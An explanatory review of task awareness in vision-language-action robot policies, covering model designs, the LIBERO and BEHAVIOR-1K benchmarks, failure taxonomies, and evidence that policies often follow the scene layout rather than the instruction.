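# Task awareness in vision-language-action models: whether robot policies know what task they are performing, and what their failures show

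## What a vision-language-action model is given as its task

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes in camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and usually the current positions of the robot's joints, and it outputs movements. Roboticists also call such a network a policy, a general term for any rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. For a long time, most robots ran pre-programmed routines or chains of separate programs for perception, planning and control. In *Pure Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trace how single networks came to replace the whole chain. These networks started from vision-language models, which learn from images and text on the web to describe pictures and answer questions about them. According to the review by Sa, Park and colleagues (2026), *Vision-Language-Action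 (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, RT-2 (2023) was the first system to show that fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) could make such a model output robot actions.

Task awareness is the degree to which a policy's behaviour depends correctly on whether someone has asked for a task, which task they asked for, which stage the work has reached and whether it is complete. Suppose a person tells a robot to put the soup in the basket and close the lid. The robot should wait for the instruction, pick up the soup and not another item, such as ketchup, leave the lid open until the soup is inside, and stop once the lid is shut. A policy can get some of these right and others wrong.

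### From instruction to movement

Sa and colleagues write a VLA policy as a function π(o, ℓ, q) → a, where o is the camera images, ℓ the instruction, q the joint readings and a an action. For an arm with n joints and a gripper, the action is a list of n + 1 numbers. Most current models output an action chunk, A = (a₁, …, a_H), which contains the next H movements. Running a large network is slow, and chunking lets one call produce many movements. It also makes the motion smoother. However, a robot that executes a full chunk doesn't use any new images until the chunk ends.

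π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, shows where the task enters. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a control step with two parts. The backbone, which is the pretrained vision-language part of the network, takes the images, the instruction and the joint readings and writes a short text naming the next subtask, for instance "pick up the soup". A smaller set of weights, the action expert, then generates the chunk. It begins with random numbers and turns them into movements in 10 rounds of refinement. The robot receives target positions 50 times a second, and simple controllers track them with no further path planning and no collision detection.

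The refinement uses flow matching. In the form Sa and colleagues give, developers blend a demonstrated chunk A with random noise z, so that x = (1 − u)z + uA for some u between 0 and 1, and train the network to output the direction A − z. At run time, the network starts with pure noise and adjusts it in the predicted directions towards a plausible chunk. The images and text influence which movement it produces.

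With s for the subtask text, the π0.5 design amounts to

p(A, s | o, ℓ) = p(A | o, s) · p(s | o, ℓ).

The original instruction ℓ appears only in the second factor. If the backbone outputs "close the lid" while the can is still on the table, the action expert cannot correct the mistake because it has no separate access to the instruction. Many VLA models map the instruction directly to movements, without this intermediate text. This removes one possible source of error but leaves no written subtask for an observer to check.

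The instruction stays the same throughout the run. The network receives the words "put the soup in the basket and close the lid" when the soup can is on the table, when it is in the basket and when the lid is shut. Any information about progress must therefore come from the images, the joint readings or some form of memory, and some models have very little of these. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains that OpenVLA, an influential open-source model, receives a single image and the instruction at each step, with no history. If the basket hides the can from the camera, nothing in that input shows that the robot has already put it there.

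### What demonstrations teach

Developers train most VLA models by behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to imitate recorded demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images o, the instruction ℓ and the robot's movement a at each moment. In its simplest form, training minimises the average of ‖π(o, ℓ) − a‖², the squared difference between the network's movement and the demonstrator's, over all recorded moments. This objective has no term for success or for using the instruction. If a certain table layout always comes with the soup task, a network that ignores the instruction and relies on the layout can reach the same low error as one that uses it.

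*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of training pairs every input with a demonstrated action. Each recorded demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete. The data therefore include no cases in which the policy should stay still, either because nobody has asked for anything or because the task is already done.

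Developers often widen the gap on purpose, to keep policies from freezing. *OpenVLA* (2024) reports that every demonstration in one real-robot dataset, BridgeData V2, began with a recorded action of all zeros. A policy trained on the raw data frequently predicted zeros and froze. Dropping the first moment of each demonstration prevented most of this. For the simulated tasks of the LIBERO benchmark, *OpenVLA* also removed every moment with almost no motion and no change in the gripper, because the policy otherwise copied the pauses and could stay stuck indefinitely. Those pauses probably would not have taught a robot to wait for instructions, since they too were paired with a task instruction. But without them, nearly every remaining example shows purposeful movement.

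The same team replayed its 2,000 LIBERO demonstrations and discarded the 307 that did not complete the task. Black and colleagues also kept only successful episodes below a certain length for the last stage of π0.5's training on robot data. This filtering is reasonable because imitation requires good examples, but it means that a policy can learn about mistakes only from those that a demonstrator corrected before completing the task.

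### The models

OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and learned from about 970,000 robot episodes. It divides the range of each of its seven action numbers into 256 bins and outputs a bin for each number in turn, much as a language model outputs words. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) introduced a faster descendant, OpenVLA-OFT, which produces a chunk of eight movements in a single pass, as continuous numbers, and can also take joint readings as input. Average success on LIBERO rose from 76.5% to 97.1%.

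π0.5 is the two-part model with the written subtask. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 series, of which N1.7 is the version that recurs most in recent tests, also splits the work: a vision-language module interprets the scene and the instruction, and a second network generates the motion by removing noise. SmolVLA is a small model on a backbone of about 500 million parameters. That is the low end of the range in *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), where most backbones have 2 to 4 billion and the largest 7 billion. X-VLA appears in the references of *Rethinking Representations for World-Action Modeling* (2026) as a "soft-prompted transformer" for many kinds of robot body; soft prompts are learned vectors that sit among a network's inputs like extra words.

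World-action models are similar to vision-language-action models but also learn to predict video, on the idea that a network that can forecast how a scene will change has learned something useful about acting in it. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested two of them in *Encoded but Not in Control*. LingBot-VA learns to predict future frames and to act within one system. Fast-WAM trains on video prediction but produces actions at run time without forecasting video first.

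### LIBERO and BEHAVIOR-1K

Much of the evidence on task awareness comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a single robot arm. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark to study lifelong learning, where a robot must learn tasks one after another without forgetting earlier ones. The full benchmark has 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. VLA researchers have settled on 40 of these tasks, grouped into four suites of ten (*DIVA*, 2026). The step limits below come from *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026).

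| Suite | What differs between its ten tasks | What the opening image gives away | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | Where the bowl to be moved stands | The task, since the placement differs each time | 220 |
| LIBERO-Object | Which item goes into the basket | Largely the task | 280 |
| LIBERO-Goal | Only the goal | Almost nothing | 300 |
| LIBERO-Long | Objects, layouts and longer sequences of actions | Usually the task | 520 |

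A policy can make fewer decisions than these limits suggest. In the settings listed there, OpenVLA-OFT executes all eight actions in a chunk before it takes a new observation, so a full LIBERO-Object run of 280 steps takes 35 calls to the network.

LIBERO-Goal has ten tasks in one kitchen scene. The instructions, which *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) reproduces, include "turn on the stove", "put the bowl on the plate" and "open the middle drawer of the cabinet". All ten tasks are feasible from the same starting layout, so only the instruction specifies which one to do. In LIBERO-Object, the scene can reveal the task. One task, listed in *TGRPO* (2025), is "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket". Each of the ten scenes holds six objects, but each target has its own set of accompanying objects, as *Where Should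 Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes. A policy can therefore learn to pick up the soup whenever that particular set of groceries appears, without using the instruction.

Hou and Zhao (2026) state in *LangGap* that when k tasks share a scene, a policy that ignores language can succeed at most 1/k of the time. This caps its success rate at 10% on LIBERO-Goal but sets no cap on LIBERO-Object, where k is in effect 1. The conditional entropy H(ℓ | v) also expresses this difference. It measures the uncertainty about the instruction ℓ that remains given only the picture v, and *LangForce* (2026) analyses it for LIBERO-Goal. The entropy is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, when ten instructions are equally likely, and zero when the layout identifies the task.

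In an early experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the sentence describing each LIBERO-Long task with a bare label such as "Task 5" and found no statistically significant difference in how well their policies learned. Those policies were much smaller than today's VLA models and lacked their pretraining, but the result shows that a policy may need little of a sentence's meaning when the sentence serves only to tell ten familiar tasks apart. Baselines now exceed 95% on LIBERO, according to *LangForce*, so scores on the original tasks reflect motor skill more than whether the instruction mattered.

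BEHAVIOR-1K is larger and much harder. It simulates 1,000 household activities in furnished rooms and outdoor spaces, where a robot must drive around as well as handle objects. A 2025 challenge used 50 of these activities. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the two winning entries, both built on π0.5, and listed "task awareness" among the things they examined.

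Both benchmarks define a task by conditions in the simulated world. LIBERO's conditions are predicates such as In(A, B) or Open(X), and a run succeeds when all of them hold. BEHAVIOR-1K also gives partial credit. Its score is Q = (g₁ + … + g_N)/N, where N is the number of subgoals and g_i is 1 if subgoal i holds at the end and 0 otherwise. Rasouli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must put three appliances in a cabinet and close it. If the robot puts all three inside but leaves the cabinet open, it scores 0.75.

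The soup task has two subgoals, soup in the basket and lid closed, and this score gives the same value to two different failures. A robot that puts the can in the basket but leaves the lid open scores 0.5, and so does one that closes the lid on an empty basket and leaves the soup on the table. The first robot stopped too early, while the second skipped a stage and made the rest of the job harder.

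### Four questions and three grades of evidence

In this field, a policy "knows" its task to the extent that its behaviour depends on the task in the right way. The word implies nothing about consciousness. In this sense, the question of whether a robot knows what it is doing divides into four questions that experiments can answer separately.

To test whether a policy detects which task it has been given, researchers can keep the table as it is, change "soup" to "ketchup" in the instruction and watch where the arm goes. They can also test whether it detects that there is a task at all by sending an empty instruction, or a request for an object that is not there, and seeing whether the arm stays put. Jang and colleagues count a run as a non-start only if the arm moves less than 5 centimetres, touches nothing and completes nothing, because an arm can move a long way without touching anything.

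Testing whether a policy knows which stage it has reached requires a task with at least two parts. For example, does the robot reach for the lid only after the can is inside, and does it go back for the can if the can falls out? The hardest of the four questions to study on standard benchmarks is whether a policy registers that it has finished. LIBERO's simulator ends the run as soon as every goal condition holds, so the policy never has to stop by itself. An ordinary LIBERO score therefore can't show whether the policy would have left the closed basket alone or opened it again.

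For each question, the evidence comes in three grades. The most direct is behaviour that changes correctly with the task. The change has to be correct because a garbled instruction may make a robot fumble, which shows that the words affect its movements but not that it follows them. Behaviour alone also cannot show where in the network a failure arose.

Researchers look for information about the task in the network's internal activations. The information is decodable if a linear probe, a simple model trained on those activations, can predict it. A probe might recover "soup" with high accuracy while the arm moves towards the ketchup, and Jiang and colleagues report mismatches of this kind. Decodability shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it.

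To show that information in a policy's activations controls its movements, an experimenter has to edit those activations during a run. For example, the experimenter might swap the pattern associated with "soup" for the one associated with "ketchup" and check whether the arm changes course to match. If it does, the information is steerable, meaning that editing it can change the policy's movements. The policy still may not use the information this way in an ordinary run, because a strong edit can push the activations to values that no camera image or instruction would produce.

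## Telling task errors from motor errors in failed runs

A robot that fails to pick up a can of soup may have reached for the wrong can, or it may have reached for the right one and missed. A success rate counts both runs as failures. In the simplest model, a policy succeeds with probability S = c · e, where c is the chance that it pursues the right task and e is the chance that it then carries out that task. A policy with c = 0.5 and e = 0.9 succeeds in 45% of runs, and so does one with c = 0.9 and e = 0.5. A developer can't tell from the success rate, even over more runs, whether to improve a policy's instruction following or its grasping. Separating c from e requires examining what the robot did during the runs.

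### What reviewers saw in 500 recordings

Rasouli and colleagues collected 500 recordings of the policy that won the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, ten for each of the 50 household tasks. They divided the recordings among eight robotics experts, who watched them and noted what went wrong for each subgoal. The team then grouped the causes into ten categories, four of which bear on task awareness.

In task confusion, the robot mixes up separate tasks. For example, it picked up the chicken and put it on the shoe rack, or carried a shoe to the kitchen and put it in the fridge. Moving a chicken to a rack takes competent motion, so this is probably not a motor error. Execution-order confusion means doing subtasks in the wrong order. The robot often picked up an object in each hand before opening the cabinet, which left no hand free for the door. Semantic confusion means mistaking one object for another,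 and abrupt termination means stopping partway through the task. The other six categories are collisions and failures of grasping, placement, navigation, object handling and particular skills such as opening or flipping.

Abrupt termination is the hardest of these to interpret, because a robot that stops may be stuck or may be acting as if the task were done. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a real robot running π0.5 that often stayed still when the container it was supposed to fill already held another object. They suggest that the policy took the task to be complete, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from video.

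Grasp failure was the most common category when Rasouli and colleagues counted each category at most once per task. Often the robot could not grip a flat object, such as a book, without first sliding it to the edge of the table. When they counted every occurrence, order confusion ranked above collision and almost matched placement failure. An error in one recording of each of 40 tasks counts as 40 under both methods, but an error in all ten recordings of eight tasks counts as 8 under the first method and 80 under the second. The change in rank therefore suggests that order confusion, where it occurs, tends to recur across trials of the same task.

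Grasp failures probably also hide some task errors, because a robot that can't pick up the chicken can't go on to wrongly put it on the shoe rack.

The review covers a single policy, and the experts had to infer causes from the recordings. The team doesn't report checking how often two experts would give the same recording the same label. The policy's behaviour also varies between runs. When the team reran it with the published weights, its scores on three tasks differed by more than 27% from the posted ones. The categories might rank somewhat differently in another 500 recordings.

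### Where different reviewers draw the line

Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, sorted failures by what it would take to correct them. They tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, both fine-tuned on the 40 standard LIBERO tasks, on the other 90 (LIBERO-90), which have 74 distinct instructions. For each model, one annotator gave a single label to each instruction the model had failed at least once, for a total of 133 instruction-model pairs.

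| Failure mode | What the robot does | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Misreads a relative reference, such as "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
| Perception failure | Takes the wrong object although the instruction names the right one | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | Reaches the right target but misjudges how far or how hard to move | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | Completes one subgoal and abandons the next | 5% | 7% |

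Task misunderstanding has a narrow meaning here. Grasping the wrong object counts as a task misunderstanding if the instruction describes the object by its relative position, and as a perception failure if the instruction names the object directly. For example, the policy misunderstands the task when it is asked for the middle bowl of a row and takes the bowl in the middle of the camera image. The figure of about half therefore depends on how many LIBERO-90 instructions use relative references, and it isn't comparable with the task confusion in the BEHAVIOR recordings.

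Kwon and colleagues also tried to repair the motor errors, which makes their study more useful than a set of labels. A person watched a failed run and wrote a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". Software turned the sentence into a small push and added it to the policy's own movements during that window. The push contains no information about which object to take or what to do next, so if the run then succeeds, the policy presumably already had the right target and plan.

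On a real arm whose base the team had moved, the corrections raised success at picking and placing a familiar object from 10 of 30 runs to 30 of 30. Success at folding a shirt and stacking boxes, where the policy never got past one step, was 0 of 30 with or without a correction. The simulated evidence is weaker because the team did not compare the corrections with a plain second attempt and wrote them only for tasks that already had the motor label. On one microwave task, the team applied the push to all 50 runs, which fixed 5 of the 9 failures but made 8 of the 41 successful runs fail.

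Xu and colleagues handled the problem by first showing that their robot had the motor skills. The real robot, running π0.5, put items in a storage box and closed it in 16 of 20 runs, and put a named vegetable on a plate in 27 of 30. They then combined two such tasks in one prompt, asking the robot to put the tea bag in the box, close the box and put the pepper on a plate. π0.5 failed all 20 runs.

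Xu and colleagues attribute all 20 of π0.5's failures to language. In 12, the policy misidentified the task, either by carrying out the wrong subtask or by switching at the wrong time. In the other eight, it was on the right task but got the object or its destination wrong. In one example, the robot put the objects for both tasks into the box and stopped. Poor motor control is an unlikely explanation, since π0.5 could do each task alone and still did well when the instructions arrived one at a time. However, the sample is small, and the team was comparing π0.5 with APT, a training method of its own. The APT policy succeeded in 13 of its 20 runs and had six language failures and one physical failure.

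*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest definitions, which it uses to check whether video-predicting models reproduce the failures of robot policies. A planning failure is an unsuitable target, subgoal or order of subgoals, including skipping a necessary step. An execution failure is an unsuccessful attempt at a suitable subgoal, such as a missed grasp or a dropped cup. Closing a cabinet before the object is inside is a planning failure even if the door closes perfectly. When a run contains several errors, the earliest clearly supported primary cause determines its type. If something blocks the camera's view of the decisive moment, the failure can remain indeterminate.

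Two experts agreed on 92% of these failure labels, and a third settled the rest. When the team reran the same simulated policies from the same starting scenes, the frequencies of planning and execution failures changed by an average of about 5 percentage points in LIBERO and 6 in RoboTwin, a two-armed benchmark. Reviewers can evidently apply the distinction consistently, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels describe visible behaviour and not its internal causes.

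The definitions conflict most plainly when a robot picks up the wrong object. If a robot asked for soup picks up the ketchup, the error is semantic confusion under Rasouli and colleagues' categories. Kwon and colleagues treat it as a perception failure, because the instruction names the soup. Xu and colleagues would call it a failure to follow language, and Zhang and colleagues would call it a planning failure. A claim that half of a policy's failures are task errors is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how such cases were classified.

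### Tracking progress automatically

People are slow at reviewing runs, and a simulator already records where every object is. *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses these positions in StageTracker, a program that follows a run through its subgoals. One of the paper's kitchen tasks is to get a pan ready for soaking by putting the pan in the sink, then adding the sponge, then turning on the water.

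1. Before any run, researchers write the task as an ordered list of subgoals g₁, …, g_K, each with a condition that the simulator can check.
2. At every step of the run, the program checks the condition for the current subgoal only.
3. When that condition holds, the program records the time, marks the subgoal as complete for good and moves to the next one.
4. At the end, if m subgoals are complete, progress is m/K. If m is less than K, the first incomplete subgoal is g_{m+1}.

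Wang and colleagues applied it to GR00T N1.5 on four tasks. They matched each ordinary run with others that had the same starting state and random seed but, for example, a rotated camera or a blurred image. A medium camera rotation and a light blur each cut the success rate by 18.8 percentage points. Of the runs that succeeded normally but failed with the rotated camera, 4 of 21 (19.0%) failed before completing any subgoal, compared with 8 of 22 (36.4%) for the light blur. This difference could easily be chance. The result for heavy blur was much clearer, with all 59 new failures coming before the first subgoal was complete.

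StageTracker records how far a run got but not why it stopped. If the pan never reaches the sink, the arm may have dropped it or may never have gone near it. Wang and colleagues point out that the first incomplete subgoal is not necessarily where the failure began. Completed subgoals also stay complete, so placing the pan in the sink still counts as complete if the robot later takes it out. Some runs of the pan task failed the benchmark's official test even though StageTracker had recorded every subgoal as complete.

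The method is also limited to policies that can already perform the tasks. The team tried two other VLA models on the same tasks under normal conditions, and the models succeeded in 1 and 2 of 40 runs. With so few successes, there was little point in testing the effect of a camera change.

### When the arm goes to the right object

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, found that policies often approached the right object but then failed to grasp it or complete the task, which is almost the opposite of what the studies reporting mostly task errors found. Their test suite, INT-ACT, has 50 simulated pick-and-place tasks with new objects, reworded instructions and distracting items. They counted a policy's intention as correct if the gripper came within a small distance of the right object at any moment. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, met this criterion in 84.5%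 of runs after fine-tuning, grasped the object in 54.4% and completed the task in 30.4%. For Magma, another VLA model, the figures were 85.4%, 46.5% and 21.6%.

The criterion is lenient. The original scenes contain only the object to be moved and its destination, so an arm could approach the right object without using the instruction. The criterion also doesn't test whether the policy has the right destination. Still, adding distracting objects lowered the fine-tuned π0's intention score only to 82.9%, which is hard to explain if the policy was ignoring the instruction entirely. The score fell much further, to 38.9%, when the tasks combined distractors with indirect wording. In one of these tasks, the instruction included the phrase "rabbit's favorite vegetable" and a toy rabbit stood on the table.

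Fang and colleagues also found that changing only the destination could shift the grasp rate for the same object by up to 40%. So e in the formula above isn't a fixed property of the arm. A change in the task can make a familiar movement fail, and a reviewer would see only a bad grasp.

Much of the disagreement between INT-ACT and the other studies seems to come from their test conditions. Xu and colleagues measured how often π0.5 followed the instruction and how often it succeeded on simulated pick-and-place tasks. With familiar objects, it followed the instruction in 98% of runs and succeeded in 84%. With new objects in new surroundings, it followed the instruction in 62% and succeeded in 50%. If every successful run also followed the instruction, motor errors account for 14 of the 16 percentage points lost to failures with familiar objects, but only 12 of the 50 lost with new objects and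 surroundings, where most failures were task errors.

### Keeping the movement fixed

A robot may also follow the form of an instruction but lack the knowledge to complete it. If told to put a cube on the picture of a certain celebrity, it might carry the cube to a picture without knowing which one shows that person. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this called Act2Answer. The robot always makes the same simple movement, placing a cube on one of two pictures, while the question changes. Every question appears twice with the pictures swapped, so a robot that always goes left scores 50%. The test has 1,720 questions in 12 categories, for a total of 3,440 runs.

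The cube's final position is more informative than success or failure alone. A cube outside both target areas suggests trouble with the movement or the instruction, whereas a cube on the wrong picture is a wrong answer. Kachaev and colleagues conclude that a policy has no usable knowledge for a category if it reliably reaches the pictures but scores close to 50%. They treat a score as evidence of knowledge only if it exceeds 50% by more than sampling error would explain.

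OpenVLA scored 89% on questions about colour and 49% on questions about time. Both require the same arm movement, so poor control cannot explain the gap. Magma scored 77% on time and 94% on celebrities. Every VLA model in the published results scored between 46% and 52% on counting.

These scores still depend on perception as well as knowledge, since a policy may fail to make out a small detail in a picture. The team removed the least legible images but doesn't think this fully separates the two. A score near chance also doesn't mean that the information is gone from the network, because linear probes recovered some of the answers from its middle layers.

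Kachaev and colleagues also compared the policies with vision-language models that answered in text, which usually scored 20 to 40 percentage points higher. This comparison is less reliable than the one between categories. PaliGemma, the model on which π0 is built, scored 47% on colour in the text version, while π0 scored 86% by moving the cube. The gap is more likely due to PaliGemma's difficulty with the text format than to π0 learning colours during robot training.

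### One failed run under each scheme

In a hypothetical run of the soup-and-lid task, the arm reaches the can, but the gripper closes beside it and lifts nothing. The robot doesn't try again, but closes the lid over the empty basket and stays there until time runs out. The table applies each scheme to this run.

| Scheme | What it would record | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Failure | Not specified |
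| BEHAVIOR partial credit | 0.5, for the closed lid | Not specified |
| Rasouli and colleagues | Grasp failure, and order confusion for the lid | Motor and task |
| Kwon and colleagues | Probably execution misalignment | Motor |
| Xu and colleagues | Physical failure, or a switch to the lid at the wrong time | Depends on the reviewer |
| Zhang and colleagues | Execution failure, if the missed grasp is the primary cause | Motor |
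| StageTracker | Progress 0 of 2, with "soup in basket" incomplete | Not specified |
| INT-ACT | Correct intention, failed grasp, failed task | Motor |
| Act2Answer | Nothing from this run, as it needs its own test | Not specified |

Partial credit counts the closed lid as progress, but StageTracker does not, because the robot has not completed the earlier soup step when the lid closes.

The more serious disagreement is over how to classify the missed grasp. The gripper did miss, so schemes that look for one early cause tend to call this a motor error. But the policy could have tried again if it had detected that its gripper was empty. Instead, it went on to the lid as if the soup were already inside. Rasouli and colleagues' review can record both errors because the experts assessed each subgoal separately.

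If a small push, like the correction Kwon and colleagues used, made the grasp succeed and the robot then finished the job, the missed grasp was enough to explain the failure. This result would not show whether the policy closes the lid only when the soup is in the basket, because after a good grasp the usual sequence of actions gives the right result either way. An experimenter could test that by taking the can out of the gripper halfway to the basket.

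## Whether the instruction or the scene decides the task

A robot that delivers soup when someone asked for ketchup has often moved well and completed the wrong task. It probably took that task from the scene, because in many robot datasets the layout of the table already predicts what the demonstrator will do.

### How much the instruction can add

If every training demonstration at one table shows the robot fetching soup, the network can learn to do the task there without using the instruction. If half of those demonstrations show it fetching ketchup instead, the images no longer show which object to fetch, so the instruction becomes useful.

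Information theory limits how useful they can be. As before, H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction ℓ that remains given the image v. I(a; ℓ | v) is the information that the instruction provides about the action a, beyond what the image already provides. *LangForce* gives the relation

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The inequality holds because the entropy of a choice between instructions cannot be negative. If two tasks are equally likely in a scene, H(ℓ | v), the information left for the instruction to supply, is 1 bit. If one task accounts for 95% of the demonstrations in the scene and the other for 5%, it is 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05), or about 0.29 bits.

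Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, turn this bound into a statement about training. They measure training error as the negative log-probability that a policy gives to the demonstrated action. The lowest average error is H(a | v, ℓ) for a policy that uses the instruction and H(a | v) for one that uses only the image. The difference between the two is exactly I(a; ℓ | v). So if H(ℓ | v) is at most some small number ε, then

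L(with instruction) ≤ L(image only) ≤ L(with instruction) + ε.

In the 95/5 case, a policy that never reads the instruction can come within 0.29 bits of the best possible error.

This means a policy can ignore language and still fit the training data well, but it doesn't prove that training will produce such a policy. Xu and colleagues further assume that the image-only solution is simpler and that networks therefore tend to learn it. That is plausible, but only experiments can test it. The bound also doesn't address what happens when someone asks for a task that was never demonstrated in a scene. If every demonstration in the scene fetches the soup, a policy that would fetch the ketchup on request fits the data as well as one that would fetch the soup regardless.

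Xu and colleagues estimated H(ℓ | v) for two datasets by training a classifier to guess the instruction from one randomly chosen frame. The estimate was 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, effectively zero, for LIBERO-Object, which has ten instructions. It was 0.072 for their own simulated pick-and-place dataset, which has 75 instructions and four objects in each scene. That seems low, given that the robot might have to pick up any of the four objects. One likely reason is that many frames come from late in a run, when the arm already holds the requested object. The opening image, from which the robot has to choose, probably leaves more uncertainty about the instruction.

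### Policies trained without instructions

*LangForce* tested the shortcut by hiding the instruction throughout training. On 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated-kitchen benchmark, the resulting policy succeeded in 44.7% of runs, compared with 47.8% for the same design trained with instructions. The differences on individual tasks were larger and went in both directions. The image-only policy did better at putting a bottle in a cabinet and closing it (70% against 46%) and much worse at moving an object from a plate to a bowl (26% against 60%). So instructions helped with some tasks, although the policy achieved most of the overall score without them.

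On LIBERO, the image-only policy scored 90.2% on Spatial, 99.6% on Object and 86.0% on Long. On Spatial and Long it was within eight points of the version with instructions, and on Object it scored slightly higher. On LIBERO-Goal it scored 9.8%, near the 10% ceiling for a policy that ignores language, while the version with instructions scored 97.4%.

The third experiment in *LangForce* is harder to interpret. The team trained both versions on two sets of real-robot recordings, BridgeData V2 and Fractal. The image-only version had a final training error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the version with instructions. It then failed almost all its runs in SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates real robot set-ups. *LangForce* treats this as a shortcut that fits the training data but fails elsewhere. But the version with instructions succeeded in 55.2% of its runs in the same simulator, which suggests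 that it got useful information from the instructions.

### Asking for another object in the same scene

A policy trained with instructions may not have learned to use them. Target replacement tests this by keeping the scene fixed and changing only the object named in the instruction. Jiang and colleagues tested four policies on the ten LIBERO-Object scenes, each with six objects, asking in turn for each of the five that were not the usual target. For example, they changed "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" to "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". They repeated the test in six real scenes with two of the policies.

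A run counted as going for an object if the arm made a committed approach to it or tried to handle it. All figures are percentages of runs.

| Setting | Policy | Went for the requested object | Completed the requested task | Went for the usual object | Completed the usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
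| LIBERO-Object | Fast-WAM | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

All four policies approached the requested object less often than random choice among the six objects would (about 17% of runs). In the simulator, missing motor skills probably don't explain this, because every replacement object is the target of one of the other nine LIBERO-Object tasks. When π0.5 approached the requested object there, it completed the task nearly nine times in ten. Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA, the two world-action models, did no better than the others, so training on video prediction did not prevent this failure.

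Earlier teams had seen the same pattern. In *LIBERO-Plus*, when Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the target object named in LIBERO-Object instructions, success fell almost to zero. In the runs they examined, a policy asked for the butter carried the soup to the basket, and one asked for the tomato sauce carried the butter.

Fei and colleagues first rewrote LIBERO instructions in richer or more roundabout language without changing the task. The success rates of ten VLA models fell by an average of 25.3 percentage points, the second-smallest drop among seven kinds of disturbance. OpenVLA-OFT fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%. But rewording can't distinguish a policy that understands paraphrases from one that ignores the text, since both should perform as before. The results with replaced targets suggested that OpenVLA-OFT was ignoring the text. The original OpenVLA was not, since its success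 rate fell from 76.5% to 26.8% when the wording changed.

### The usual object or the usual place

In target replacement, the usual object is also in its usual place, so the test can't show whether the policy is reaching for the object or the location. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) also changed the scene in *LIBERO-PRO*. When they replaced the salad dressing with a can of soup but still asked for the salad dressing, the policy picked up the soup. When they moved the target, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero beyond a displacement of 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 tolerated displacements up to about 0.4. A policy that seems to be reaching for a familiar object may therefore sometimes be repeating a memorised movement towards a spot on the table.

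Zhou and colleagues also replaced the instruction with strings such as "xxx", and the policy fetched the salad dressing along nearly the same path. These examples come from individual runs, so they show that the behaviour occurs but not how often.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from INT-ACT's, measured how often the scene overrides the instruction on a larger set of tasks. Its benchmark, LIBERO-CF, has 50 tasks that are feasible in LIBERO layouts but rare or absent in the fine-tuning data for those layouts. Some ask for objects that previously served only as background, and others ask for objects the policy never saw during fine-tuning. The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object, whether the robot completed the requested task, and whether it instead did the task it had learned for that layout.

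On average, OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in 4.7% of runs and completed the requested task in 0.4%, while it completed the old task in 78.6%. π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of runs, completed the requested task in 13.2% and completed the old task in 60.9%. π0 completed both the requested task (9.6%) and the old task (45.0%) less often than π0.5.

Fang and colleagues then removed the usual object from the table and repeated 15 of the tasks with the same instructions. Averaged over the three policies, contact with the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success rose from 20% to 40%. The usual object therefore seems to draw the arm away from the requested one, although a less crowded table also makes it easier to touch the requested object by accident. Even with the usual object gone, OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested one in only 31.9% of runs.

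### Destinations and other parts of the instruction

Hou and Zhao changed other parts of the instruction as well as the object. They added 59 tasks to the 40 standard ones, all in existing LIBERO scenes, and ran π0.5 on each 20 times. Success was 93.8% on the standard tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. When the new instruction named a different object, π0.5 succeeded in 29.3% of runs. When the instruction kept the same object but named a different destination, such as the stove instead of the plate, π0.5 failed all 260 runs.

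Hou and Zhao conclude that the destination is the part of the instruction that policies neglect most. The success rate was zero, but the paper doesn't report how many of those runs ended with the object at the old destination and how many failed along the way. The policy may also have had difficulty carrying out a placement it had never practised.

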